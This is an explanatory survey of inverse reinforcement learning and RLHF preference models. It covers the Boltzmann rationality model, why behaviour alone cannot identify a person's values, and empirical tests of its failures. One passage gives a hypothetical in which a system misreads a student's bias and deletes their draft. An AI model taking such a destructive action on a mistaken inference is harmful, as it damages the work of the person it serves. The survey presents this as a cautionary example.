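The Boltzmann model of human behaviour can be wrong without making any wrong predictions in a single environment, although a wrong model should make them somewhere. Skalse and Abate point out that if the reward function is unrestricted, the model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability.

To see why, let π(a|s) be the probability with which a person really takes action a in situation s, and give each action the value

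$$Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \pi(a \mid s)$$

With these values the Boltzmann formula gives back π exactly, because exp undoes the logarithm and the probabilities already add up to 1. For a single decision, such as lunch, that is the whole construction. In a sequence of decisions, the value of an action also includes what it leads to, so the learner subtracts that part to find the reward:

$$R(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

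Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next situation. The subtraction is always defined, so every such policy has a reward function that explains it.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a similar result for the maximal causal entropy model and count how many numbers in the reward function remain undetermined. With n situations and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. Behaviour supplies only n(k − 1), since the probabilities in each situation add up to 1. The learner can therefore choose n numbers freely and still match the behaviour, so it cannot use that behaviour to check the model. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity is a property of the model, which no estimation method or amount of data can change.

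A test of fit compares the recorded choices with the model's predictions under the best-fitting reward function. Here that function predicts the recorded shares exactly, so the test shows no discrepancy, whether the person followed the Boltzmann formula, gave in to temptation or misread the menu. More records make the shares more precise, but the learner then fits those shares too.

The Boltzmann model gives every action a nonzero probability, so an action the person never takes contradicts it in principle, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible learners to treat the action as very unlikely. Correlated errors are more useful evidence. The result covers only how often the person takes each action in each situation, but the model also assumes that errors are independent, so someone who keeps taking the same detour to work can contradict it. Even this evidence can disappear if the learner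 treats yesterday's route as part of today's situation.

At r = −1.39, the model fits the counter orders from the lunch example perfectly, predicting salads on 10 of the 50 days, as recorded. A researcher who had only these orders would find nothing wrong with the model and would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. That conclusion would be wrong if the person wants salad but gives in when the doughnuts are in sight, yet the model would fit the orders equally well.

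Even the ten salads have two possible explanations. Value learners usually treat them as mistakes, but Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how economists derive the same formula for someone who makes no mistakes. In this derivation, the value of each option shifts from day to day for reasons that the person knows and the observer does not, and the person always takes the best option. If the shifts follow a certain distribution, the observer sees Boltzmann probabilities. A system meant to correct people's mistakes would need to know whether the person chose the ten salads by mistake or wanted a salad on those days, and it cannot tell from the shares alone.

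### Inferring the human model as well

Instead of assuming a human model, a learner could try to infer one together with the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this fails without further assumptions, even if the learner already knows what the person does in every situation. A human model and a reward function are compatible if the model, given that reward function, produces the person's behaviour. Every reward function is compatible with some human model, because one possible model produces that behaviour whatever the reward function is.

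Behaviour alone therefore cannot narrow down what the person values. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate pairs, all of which explain the behaviour perfectly:

| Human model | Reward function | What it implies about the lunches |
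|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed choices whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The person does not care what they eat |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every order was exactly what the person wanted |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Every order was the worst one available |

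Behaviour also cannot distinguish a sensible pair of human model and reward function from a pair in which both are reversed. The reversed pair flips the sign of the reward function and assumes that the person pursues the opposite of whatever reward function they have. The two reversals cancel, so both pairs predict the same behaviour. In the Boltzmann formula, this means changing the signs of both β and r. With β = 1 and r = −1.39, the person takes the salad 20% of the time. With β = −1 and r = +1.39, the person prefers salad but tends to choose the worse dish, and also takes the salad 20% of the time. Researchers normally exclude the reversed pair by requiring β to be positive. This is a very reasonable assumption about people, but no list of orders could establish it.

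Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a learner cannot rule out these explanations by preferring simpler ones. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the human model on the reward function produces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Each degenerate pair is just the behaviour plus a few lines of code, such as "give 1 if this is what the person does", so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing two signs also takes only a few lines, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the sensible one.

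A sensible pair has to contain much more information than the behaviour does. It must specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgements about what counts as a mistake, which differ between cultures and people. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner that prefers simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs.

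They offer this last step as a conjecture, with informal arguments for it. A program's length also depends on its language, so they have to assume one in which the basic operations are short. The argument about reversed signs is more secure, because it does not depend on how complicated human biases are.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions", not learned from observation, about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. A value learner also needs some normative assumptions, and "β is positive" is a small one.

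### Rejecting a model and choosing its replacement

Behaviour can still show that a particular human model is wrong. Skalse and Abate's result applies to one environment with unrestricted rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann's applies to a learner that can adopt any human model. Someone testing one fixed model can avoid both problems by requiring the same reward function to explain more of the data.

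In the lunch example, the Boltzmann model with a single r is wrong. It predicts the same share of salads in the morning and at the counter, but the actual shares were 80% and 20%. The 100 orders are about 230 million times more probable with a separate r for each setting than with the best single r.

But that model assumes both Boltzmann choice and a constant r, and the orders do not show which assumption to drop. At least three repairs fit the data perfectly. The learner can let r differ between the settings. It can keep r at +1.39 and add a temptation at the counter that makes the doughnut 2.77 more attractive without making it any better for the person. Or it can keep r at −1.39 and add morning guilt that does the same for the salad. All three predict the same orders in both settings, so more orders cannot distinguish them, but they differ on which dish is better for the person.

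A plausible repair to the model can also be badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A learner that allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night. A system acting on that inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

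Watching the person in other situations can help, but only in combination with assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a very strong hand who calls against an opponent who has been playing confidently. She may want the money and have concluded that he is unlikely to hold the one hand that beats hers. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds that hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both are consistent with the call. An observer could watch what she does when she knows his cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that people who interpret each other this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

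Even with the right model of human rationality, a learner may be unable to tell from behaviour which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) considers a learner with an exact model of how a person discounts the future. If the person does not discount exponentially, some reward functions explain the behaviour equally well but have different best policies for a system that discounts exponentially.

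### Data that make the error visible

Four kinds of data can expose a wrong human model. The first three leave the learner less freedom to adjust the reward function, and the last adds evidence about values that does not come from the observed choices.

Cao and colleagues consider two people with the same reward function, or one person observed twice, in environments that differ in the discount factor or in what actions do. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits the behaviour in both, up to an added constant. If none fits, either the human model is wrong or the reward function was not the same in both. Counting the equations in their proof shows that, with n situations and k actions, the behaviour must satisfy n(k − 2) + 1 conditions before any reward function can fit. The lunch example has one situation and two dishes, so the only condition is that the two shares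 be equal. A grid of 100 squares with five possible moves has 301 conditions.

The environments have to differ enough that the candidate reward functions predict clearly different behaviour, since otherwise small errors in the estimated shares can hide the difference. In the stopover example, reward functions A and B fitted equally well. But on trips where the traveller could end the journey at the stopover, they would still go straight to the original destination 73% of the time under A and almost never under B.

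*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends this approach to three environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner choose the environments and show that a few can be enough to resolve this ambiguity. Their result assumes that the person acts optimally. When the learner does not know how the person departs from optimal choice, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies, and observing more environments may not help.

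Changing the menu is another way to change the environment. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the Boltzmann model from axioms, one of which requires the ratio between the probabilities of two options to depend only on the difference in their values. With just two options, any increasing function of that difference satisfies the axioms, so choices between salads and doughnuts alone cannot show whether the Boltzmann curve has the right shape. With three or more, only the Boltzmann formula does. Suppose the kitchen adds soup in the morning and the person takes it 25% of the time. The Boltzmann model predicts that salads will still outnumber doughnuts four to one, at 60% and 15%. If the soup replaces only salads, the shares are 55% and 20%, and no fixed values for the three dishes can explain both menus.

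Behaviour can reveal a wrong human model when the reward space is restricted. On the 100-square grid, behaviour supplies 400 independent probabilities. If the reward function has only three weights, for distance, lava and grass, a wrong human model will usually leave some of those probabilities unexplained. *Human irrationality* gives a clear example, in which a person can pursue one of two rewards at the risk of falling into a hole. A rational person stays away regardless of which reward is larger, while an optimistic person goes for the larger one. If the learner considers only these reward functions, repeatedly taking the risk is evidence against rationality under all of them.

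Requiring the reward to stay the same over time also restricts which reward functions the learner can consider, and Cao and colleagues note that there may then be none that explains an observed policy. The learner found no rational plan that fitted Alice's nine-day delay only because it assumed the task had the same value throughout. If it had allowed a separate reward for each day, it could have explained the delay without assuming she was biased.

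However, a restriction on the reward function may be wrong. If a walker likes shade and the learner has no weight for shade, the walker's detours will look like bad planning. Large systems often use very flexible reward functions instead. Rawat and Rust describe a model of route preferences with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. It improved route quality by 16–24%, but a good fit from such a flexible reward function is weak evidence that the model of human rationality is right.

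**Tasks with a known reward.** If the learner already knows the reward function, it can't revise its reward estimate to fit surprising behaviour. The human model then makes a definite prediction for every choice, and a mismatch is direct evidence against that model. An experimenter can come close to this by paying people for points, and so knowing roughly what they want during the task. Such tasks also help with choosing a replacement model, because they show what people do with a given reward function. But participants may care about things besides the points, such as finishing early, and they may make different mistakes in other tasks. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people plan in the same way across tasks, since they may have rules of thumb for particular tasks.

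**Statements about mistakes.** When a person eats a doughnut and says they wish they had ordered the salad, the statement provides evidence that the order does not. Suppose a learner assumes that people express regret 60% of the time after choosing the dish they like less and 10% of the time after choosing the one they prefer. The person eats ten doughnuts and expresses regret about six. Each regret multiplies the odds that they prefer salad by 6, and each doughnut without regret multiplies them by 0.44, so the ten together multiply the odds by about 1,800.

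The 60% and 10% are assumptions too. If people mostly say they regret the doughnuts they enjoyed, the same statements are equally strong evidence for the opposite conclusion. Armstrong and Mindermann also review evidence that people's answers about their own values change with the order of the questions, that people miss some of their own biases, and that some change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. Statements are still useful because a learner can ask about the choices it is unsure of, but it needs a model of how people report their values as well as how they choose.

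### An attempt to learn human biases

Shah and colleagues tested whether a neural network could learn a person's biases without a programmer specifying them. The network takes a map and a reward function and predicts what the person will do. They assumed that the person plans in the same way on similar maps. That assumption alone does not rule out the explanation with reversed signs, in which the person minimises the negative of their true reward, so they tested two versions of the learner, each with a further assumption. One version was given the rewards for some tasks, learned from those how the person planned, and then inferred the rewards in the rest. The other assumed that the person was close to optimal, so it first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

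The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded or penalised squares, and 8,000 demonstrations for each simulated person. In the version with known rewards, the learner was given the rewards for 7,000 of these and had to infer them for the other 1,000. Of the twelve simulated people, one was optimal. The others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, or had Boltzmann noise added. The score was the reward a system would earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a share of the maximum.

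| How the network modelled the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to follow the Boltzmann model | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned, with no such starting point | 2.6% |

Learning the biases therefore beat assuming the wrong model, but the network was an imperfect planner. With an optimal person, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while the learned ones scored between 86% and 89%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. In their detailed results, however, the exact planner's performance depended on whether the simulated people made random errors. When they made none, the exact planner, which assumed near-optimal behaviour, beat both learned versions on all five biases. With random errors it sometimes scored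 below 10%, and its average over all twelve people was only 71.9%. Shah and colleagues suggest that people who make no random errors tend to reach the best square eventually, so a learner can do well by noticing where they stop. If so, these grids were a mild test of how bias affects inferred values.

The last row of the table comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The network with no starting point predicted the optimal person's moves on new maps 72.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner, and it also predicted better for all five biases without noise. Yet its inferred rewards scored only 2.6% for each of the twelve people, which suggests that they had little to do with what any of those people valued. A researcher who chose between the two networks by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the wrong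 one.

All of this was in simulation, and few people would provide 8,000 demonstrations. Later work has reduced how much the learner has to infer. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) fits one reward function to two sets of demonstrations, one given without guidance and one given after the robot points out features the person may have neglected. Each set has its own rationality parameters, which allow for closer attention to some features than to others. The method can combine the sets because it assumes the person's values stayed the same while their attention changed. But its developers tuned the rationality levels on simulated feedback, so the work does not show that real demonstrations can determine rationality and reward together.

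## How people depart from the Boltzmann model

Several groups have compared the Boltzmann model's predictions with people's choices, often in tasks with a known reward. The departures they found have different causes and appear differently in the records, so a tester can look for each one separately. Most of the experiments were small and used simple games, so they are better evidence of where the model tends to fail than of how badly it fails in everyday use.

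### Care that varies with the task

Many value learners use the same β for every kind of feedback, often 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give demonstrations and comparisons for the same five reward functions. They saw a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, each worth a stated reward per step. For demonstrations, they used the arrow keys to steer a marker to a goal while the game ran at six steps a second. If they pressed nothing, the marker kept moving in its last direction. For comparisons, they looked at two finished routes for as long as they liked, with a count of the steps on each colour.

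The researchers estimated β from the feedback on four of the reward functions and used it to infer the fifth. With demonstrations, the estimate worked significantly better than setting β to 1 (p = 0.02). With comparisons, it made no significant difference (p = 0.34), because people answered almost optimally. The researchers had deliberately made demonstrations the harder task, so the result shows that β can depend on the interface, but not that demonstrations are noisier in general. Everyone also gave all their demonstrations first, so they knew the grid better when they compared routes.

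If β differs between demonstrations and comparisons, a value fitted to one will predict too many or too few errors in the other. The size of β also affects which kind of feedback a learner should ask for. In simulations where people were equally careful with both, demonstrations were more informative at high β and comparisons at low β. Someone giving a demonstration chooses among all possible routes, and a careless person often takes one that reveals little about the reward. A comparison can offer only two routes, both chosen to be informative.

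Other researchers let β vary in different ways. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function of the situation. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) gives each annotator a separate value, from 0 for someone who answers at random to 1 for someone who follows the standard Bradley-Terry model. These models are easy to fit, but they change only how strongly choices depend on value. As long as β is positive, the better option is still more probable, so they cannot describe a person who reliably picks the worse one.

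A β that varies widely between tasks can also be a sign of bias. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, the best-fitting β barely changed across reward functions, but it did change when the simulated people were too optimistic or too pessimistic about chance events. So a tester who finds very different values of β in tasks of similar difficulty has reason to suspect something other than carelessness. A steady β is much weaker evidence that there is no bias. For extremely short-sighted simulated people, β was steady and the Boltzmann model fitted closely, yet the learner still inferred the reward less well than one that accounted for the bias.

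### Near-copies on the menu

Each option adds to the sum in the Boltzmann formula, even if it hardly differs from another. Suppose two routes around an obstacle, one on each side, are equally good, and a person goes left half the time. If two more routes are added that are almost the same as the one on the right, the model predicts that the person will go left only a quarter of the time. Economists have known about this problem since at least 1960. It matters more in robotics, where paths vary continuously, so every path has countless near-copies.

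Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, tested the Boltzmann model's prediction online with 80 recruits, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path of equal length, and 47.5% went left. The other group saw the same two paths plus two more of the same length on the right. From the first group's choices, the model predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, but 41% did.

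Their own model, LESS, divides the weight of each path by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{\exp(R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi'} s(\xi, \xi')}$$

Here ξ is a path, R(ξ) is its reward, and s(ξ, ξ′) measures how similar two paths are. Three near-identical paths share the weight of one, so LESS predicts that the proportion going left will stay at 47.5%. The difference between 47.5% and 41% could easily be due to chance.

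The evidence against the Boltzmann model is weaker than the published result (p < 0.05) implies. The second group had only 37 people, and the test treats the first group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from about 40 people. Allowing for chance in both groups, the choices are about 1.8 standard errors from the Boltzmann prediction, slightly short of the usual significance threshold. The error is still in the expected direction, since few people would regard three almost identical paths as three separate reasons to go right.

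In the lunch example, suppose the kitchen adds a second salad that differs only in its dressing, and the person has no preference between the two. They still choose a salad on 80% of mornings. With r at +1.39, the Boltzmann model predicts a salad on 89% of mornings. To fit the observed 80%, the learner lowers its estimate of each salad's value to +0.69, half of what it was, although the person's tastes have not changed.

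A tester can look for this error when a menu grows, as it did with the soup, by checking whether the new option takes choices mainly from the options it resembles. Even with a fixed menu, near-copies affect how much a learner infers from a demonstration. The Boltzmann model treats the demonstration as weak evidence about the reward if many possible paths resemble the one the person took, and as strong evidence if few do.

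### Mistakes that repeat

To allow for repeated mistakes, Laidlaw and Dragan assume that a person settles on a complete policy π and keeps to it, and that better policies are more probable:

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(\beta J(\pi))$$

where J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. If someone takes a detour today, the same detour becomes more probable tomorrow, and the learner doesn't have to revise the reward function to predict it.

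Laidlaw and Dragan tested this on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Each model was given the goal and had to predict a player's next move from the moves so far. In all three kitchens, the Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a network trained to imitate other human players, although it had no data on human play before the game began and each game lasted less than three minutes. In each kitchen, they also found a player who kept returning to the same position and making the same inefficient move, while the Boltzmann model kept predicting that the player would do something else.

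Repeated mistakes may not explain all of the improvement. In a simpler test, simulated people walked back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. The policy model predicted better than the Boltzmann model even for people who picked a side at random on each trip, because it learned that they never turned back halfway. The Overcooked result shows that a player's past moves contain information that the Boltzmann model does not use.

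Treating repeated choices as independent also makes a value learner too confident. Suppose the person in the lunch example decides once a week and then orders the same dish five times. The 100 orders represent only 20 decisions, so the standard error of the pooled estimate should be about 0.45, not 0.20. A tester can detect this by checking whether the same choice repeats in longer runs than independent errors would produce.

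### Judging a clip by where it leads

When people compare short clips of behaviour, the usual model assumes that they add up the rewards within each clip. But a clip can end in a much better position than it started in. Imagine one car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost nothing so far, so its summed reward is higher, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, use this example to argue that people respond to regret, which measures how far behaviour falls short of the best available. In a task without chance events,

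$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{summed reward} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the total reward that the best possible behaviour would earn from a given position. Suppose every step costs 1. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a summed reward of −2. The steps towards the goal have a regret of 0. The steps away have a regret of 4, two for the steps themselves and two for the extra distance back.

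Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step lost a small amount that coins could offset. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The table shows how well each model predicted preferences it was not fitted to. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to people's answers, so lower is better.

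| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Boltzmann with summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Boltzmann with regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret is clearly the better model here, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because people could say that two clips were equally good, and no model can do better than guessing on those answers.

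The researchers also checked pairs of clips that all had the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. Testers can look for this pattern in their own data, but it should disappear when the two models are identical. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) points out that, without chance events, this happens for clips that begin in the same position and run to the end of the task. A tester who has both complete and partial clips can therefore check whether the summed-reward model fits the complete ones better.

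### Gambles and delays

The delivery game had no chance events, so it cannot show how people treat risk. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reviews well-known findings from psychology that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains of the same size and give disproportionate weight to immediate rewards.

*Human irrationality* uses a formula in which a gain of x counts as ln(1 + x) and a loss of x counts as −c ln(1 + x), where c sets how much worse losses feel. Suppose c = 2 and a person is offered a coin toss that wins 20 or loses 5. The average of the two adjusted values is −0.27 and refusing is worth 0, so the person leans towards refusing. If 10 is added to every outcome, the choice is between a certain 10 and a toss for 30 or 5. The toss is now worth 2.61 and the certain 10 is worth 2.40, so the person leans towards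 accepting. A Boltzmann learner that assumes value is proportional to money predicts the same behaviour both times, because adding 10 to every outcome leaves the differences between them unchanged.

When rewards are delayed, testers can look for preferences that reverse as the wait gets shorter. In the simplest form of hyperbolic discounting, a reward of x after t days is worth x/(1 + kt). With k = 1, the person prefers 10 today to 15 tomorrow (10 against 7.5), but prefers 15 in 31 days to 10 in 30 days (0.47 against 0.32). No constant discount factor produces both preferences. A tester cannot detect this reversal if every choice in the dataset involves the same delay, or detect a departure involving losses if nothing can be lost.

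### Raters of chatbot answers

Most comparisons used to train language models are between complete answers to the same prompt. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, note that the difference between summed reward and regret mostly disappears in this setting. Cyclic preferences, which the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent, are still a problem.

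A cycle can appear even when every rater is perfectly consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three people and three answers:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | C | A | B |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | A | B | C |

Of three people comparing answers A, B and C, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split every time. It would make three people with firm opinions look indifferent.

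Statisticians have found cycles in real comparisons, though these findings don't concern chatbot raters in particular. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, observe that researchers rarely check for cycles, and their tests found substantial, previously unnoticed ones in existing datasets. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, report that a model that allows cycles outperforms Bradley-Terry on real data. They expect cycles especially in games that involve several skills, where one player's strength may match another's weakness.

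Models of this kind give each pair of options its own number. The only requirement is that the number for A against B is minus the number for B against A. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a version for language models that computes these numbers with little computation by giving each answer several scores instead of one. With two scores, u and v, the advantage of A over B can be u(A)v(B) − v(A)u(B). If the points (u, v) for three answers are equally spaced around a circle centred on the origin, each answer beats the next, as in rock, paper, scissors.

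When raters disagree without producing a cycle, the Bradley-Terry model may still fit the vote totals perfectly. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. The raters largely agreed on some answers and differed widely on others. A single score per answer cannot distinguish a pair that everybody finds about equal from a pair that splits people into two camps, because both lead to an even vote.

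Collecting more pairwise comparisons may not help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that comparisons of two answers cannot reveal what types of rater there are, but rankings of three or more can. Suppose each rater compares just one pair, and half of them would rank the answers A, B, C while the other half would rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly, as if everyone had answered at random. If each rater instead ranked all three answers, only two of the six possible orders would appear.

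Filtering sometimes removes the evidence of disagreement before anyone fits a model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public dataset with over 6,400 annotators, kept the three annotations for each task that agreed most and averaged them. If five people had split three to two, the three who agreed could be all that remained. This is a sensible way to remove careless answers, but anyone testing the Bradley-Terry model should start from the original annotations.

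People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier verdicts. They repeated their preference 73.9% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. The Boltzmann model predicts a difference in this direction, but the 58.6% comes from only 29 comparisons, so the difference could easily be chance. The 73.9% is more of a problem for the model, because it means people didn't repeat a strong preference about a quarter of the time.

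Agreement among raters can also be misleading. Horter and colleagues give the example of the Linda problem, an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares deeply about discrimination. They then say which is more probable, that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which cannot be more probable than the first. If raters judged chatbot answers in this way, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices would estimate a large difference in quality, and adding raters would only make that estimate more certain. Exposing the error requires questions with known correct answers, because checking whether raters agree would not reveal it.

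It is less clear how often raters make such mistakes in practice. Horter and colleagues built their training data by marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four, so their results don't measure the real rate. Raters can also depart from the model on purpose. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the norms they wanted it to have.

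### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left the chosen model unchanged and tried to make people's answers follow it, without changing what people wanted. They used the delivery game, so they knew the true rewards, and compared each group with a control group of about the same size.

| What the researchers did | Model they aimed for | People in the group | Did answers move towards it? | Did the learner infer better rewards? |
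|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the summed reward or regret of each clip | Summed reward | 39 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate it | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | No |
| | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it, then switched to a new game | Summed reward | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Reworded the question | Summed reward | 9 | Slightly | Yes |
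| | Regret | 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Even this small change had an effect, so a human model that fits answers to one wording may not fit answers to another.

Rewording a question can also have an unintended effect. In a version of the game where tunnels sent the van to a random exit, the researchers asked one group which path they would prefer to start with. This wording was meant to make people consider both the rewards in the clip and where the van ended up, even if luck had put it there. The answers shifted significantly only towards regret, which ignores luck.

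In the new game, people who had learned to calculate regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect the task tired them. These people also had little room to improve. The regret model fitted untrained people's answers better than the summed-reward model fitted trained people's answers, which supports the earlier finding that regret is closer to how people naturally judge.

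The one failure in the last column has a different cause. In a game that can end early, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the van's best plan. If each step had a reward of 1 instead of −1, the van would do best by never reaching the destination. The learner can't tell these rewards apart from such comparisons, even if the person making them follows the summed-reward model perfectly.

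These results need testing in larger studies. Except in the first experiment, each group had nine or ten people, who gave about 50 answers each. The significance tests treat answers as independent, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so the reported p-values are probably too small. Outside a game, nobody knows the true rewards, so it would be hard to tell whether training had made people express their values more clearly or had led them to express something else.

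### Where the simple model does well

The Boltzmann model often gives good results in spite of these errors. When Knox and colleagues inferred rewards from their players' preferences, both the summed-reward model and the regret model led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences. With 90 or fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. The better human model therefore mainly reduced the number of preferences needed in this game. However, the comparison favored the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of preferences specifically to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model did worse than a van moving at random.

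Bradley-Terry also works well for ranking a few products by overall popularity. For *WorldJen* (2026), a test of video generators, seven annotators cast 2,696 votes on pairs of videos from six systems. The ranking stayed stable when the researchers repeatedly resampled the votes at random. This stability rules out chance as the reason for the order, but it does not test the model's assumptions, since the pooled lunch estimate of zero would be just as stable.

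Richer models also have drawbacks. The policy model needs a neural network to represent a distribution of policies, and Laidlaw and Dragan tested it only where the reward was known. They expect it to improve reward inference but have not shown that it does. They also trained robots to cook alongside a simulated human partner. Robots trained with the policy model did better than those trained with the Boltzmann model, but giving them a memory of their partner's earlier moves made little difference. This is surprising because the new model was developed so that robots could learn from earlier moves, though the researchers suggest that robots with a memory may be harder to train.

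A richer model can even do worse than the one it replaces. Bobu and colleagues simulated people who followed either LESS or the Boltzmann model, with 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each. Inference was more accurate when the learner used the model that the simulated people followed. They then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. A learner cannot list every path the arm could take, so it works from a random sample, and a good method should give similar answers whichever sample it draws. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop and the learner saw one demonstration, LESS gave more consistent answers when the samples had up to 100 paths, and there was no difference at 300 or more. With all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues did not know the people's true preferences, so they could not say whether it was also more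 accurate.

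## Testing the model on recorded choices

Developers usually train a value learner on choices that somebody has already recorded. If the fitted human model cannot produce data that look like those records, it is wrong. Checking this takes five steps, shown here on the hundred lunches:

1. Fit the model. With β = 1 and a single r for all 100 orders, the estimate is r = 0, with a standard error of 0.2.
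2. Simulate new data. Draw a value of r from the posterior, use it to generate 50 morning orders and 50 counter orders, and repeat this a few thousand times.
3. Choose a statistic, a single number that summarises a dataset, and make it one that a known bias would disturb. If doughnuts are tempting when the person can see them, the share of salads should fall at the counter, so a suitable statistic is the morning share minus the counter share.
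4. Compare. The real gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The simulated gaps average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the real gap is six standard deviations away.
5. Judge whether the misfit matters for the reward. Refit the model with each plausible repair and see whether the repaired models agree about what is better for the person. Adding temptation at the counter gives r = +1.39 and adding guilt in the morning gives −1.39, so here they disagree about which dish is better.

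The chi-squared test, the standard test for a table of counts, gives the same answer as step 4. The model predicts 25 orders of each dish in each setting, and the person ordered 40, 10, 10 and 40. Squaring each difference, dividing by 25 and adding the results gives a value of 36, with one degree of freedom. If the model were right, the value would exceed 3.84 in 5% of datasets and would exceed 36 in about two in a billion.

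The verdict depends on the statistic, as the same 100 orders show:

| Statistic | Real data | Simulated average | Simulated spread | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall share of salads | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.07 | Perfect fit |
| Average of −ln(probability the model gave each order) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Almost none | Perfect fit |
| Morning share minus counter share | 0.60 | 0 | 0.10 | Six standard deviations out |

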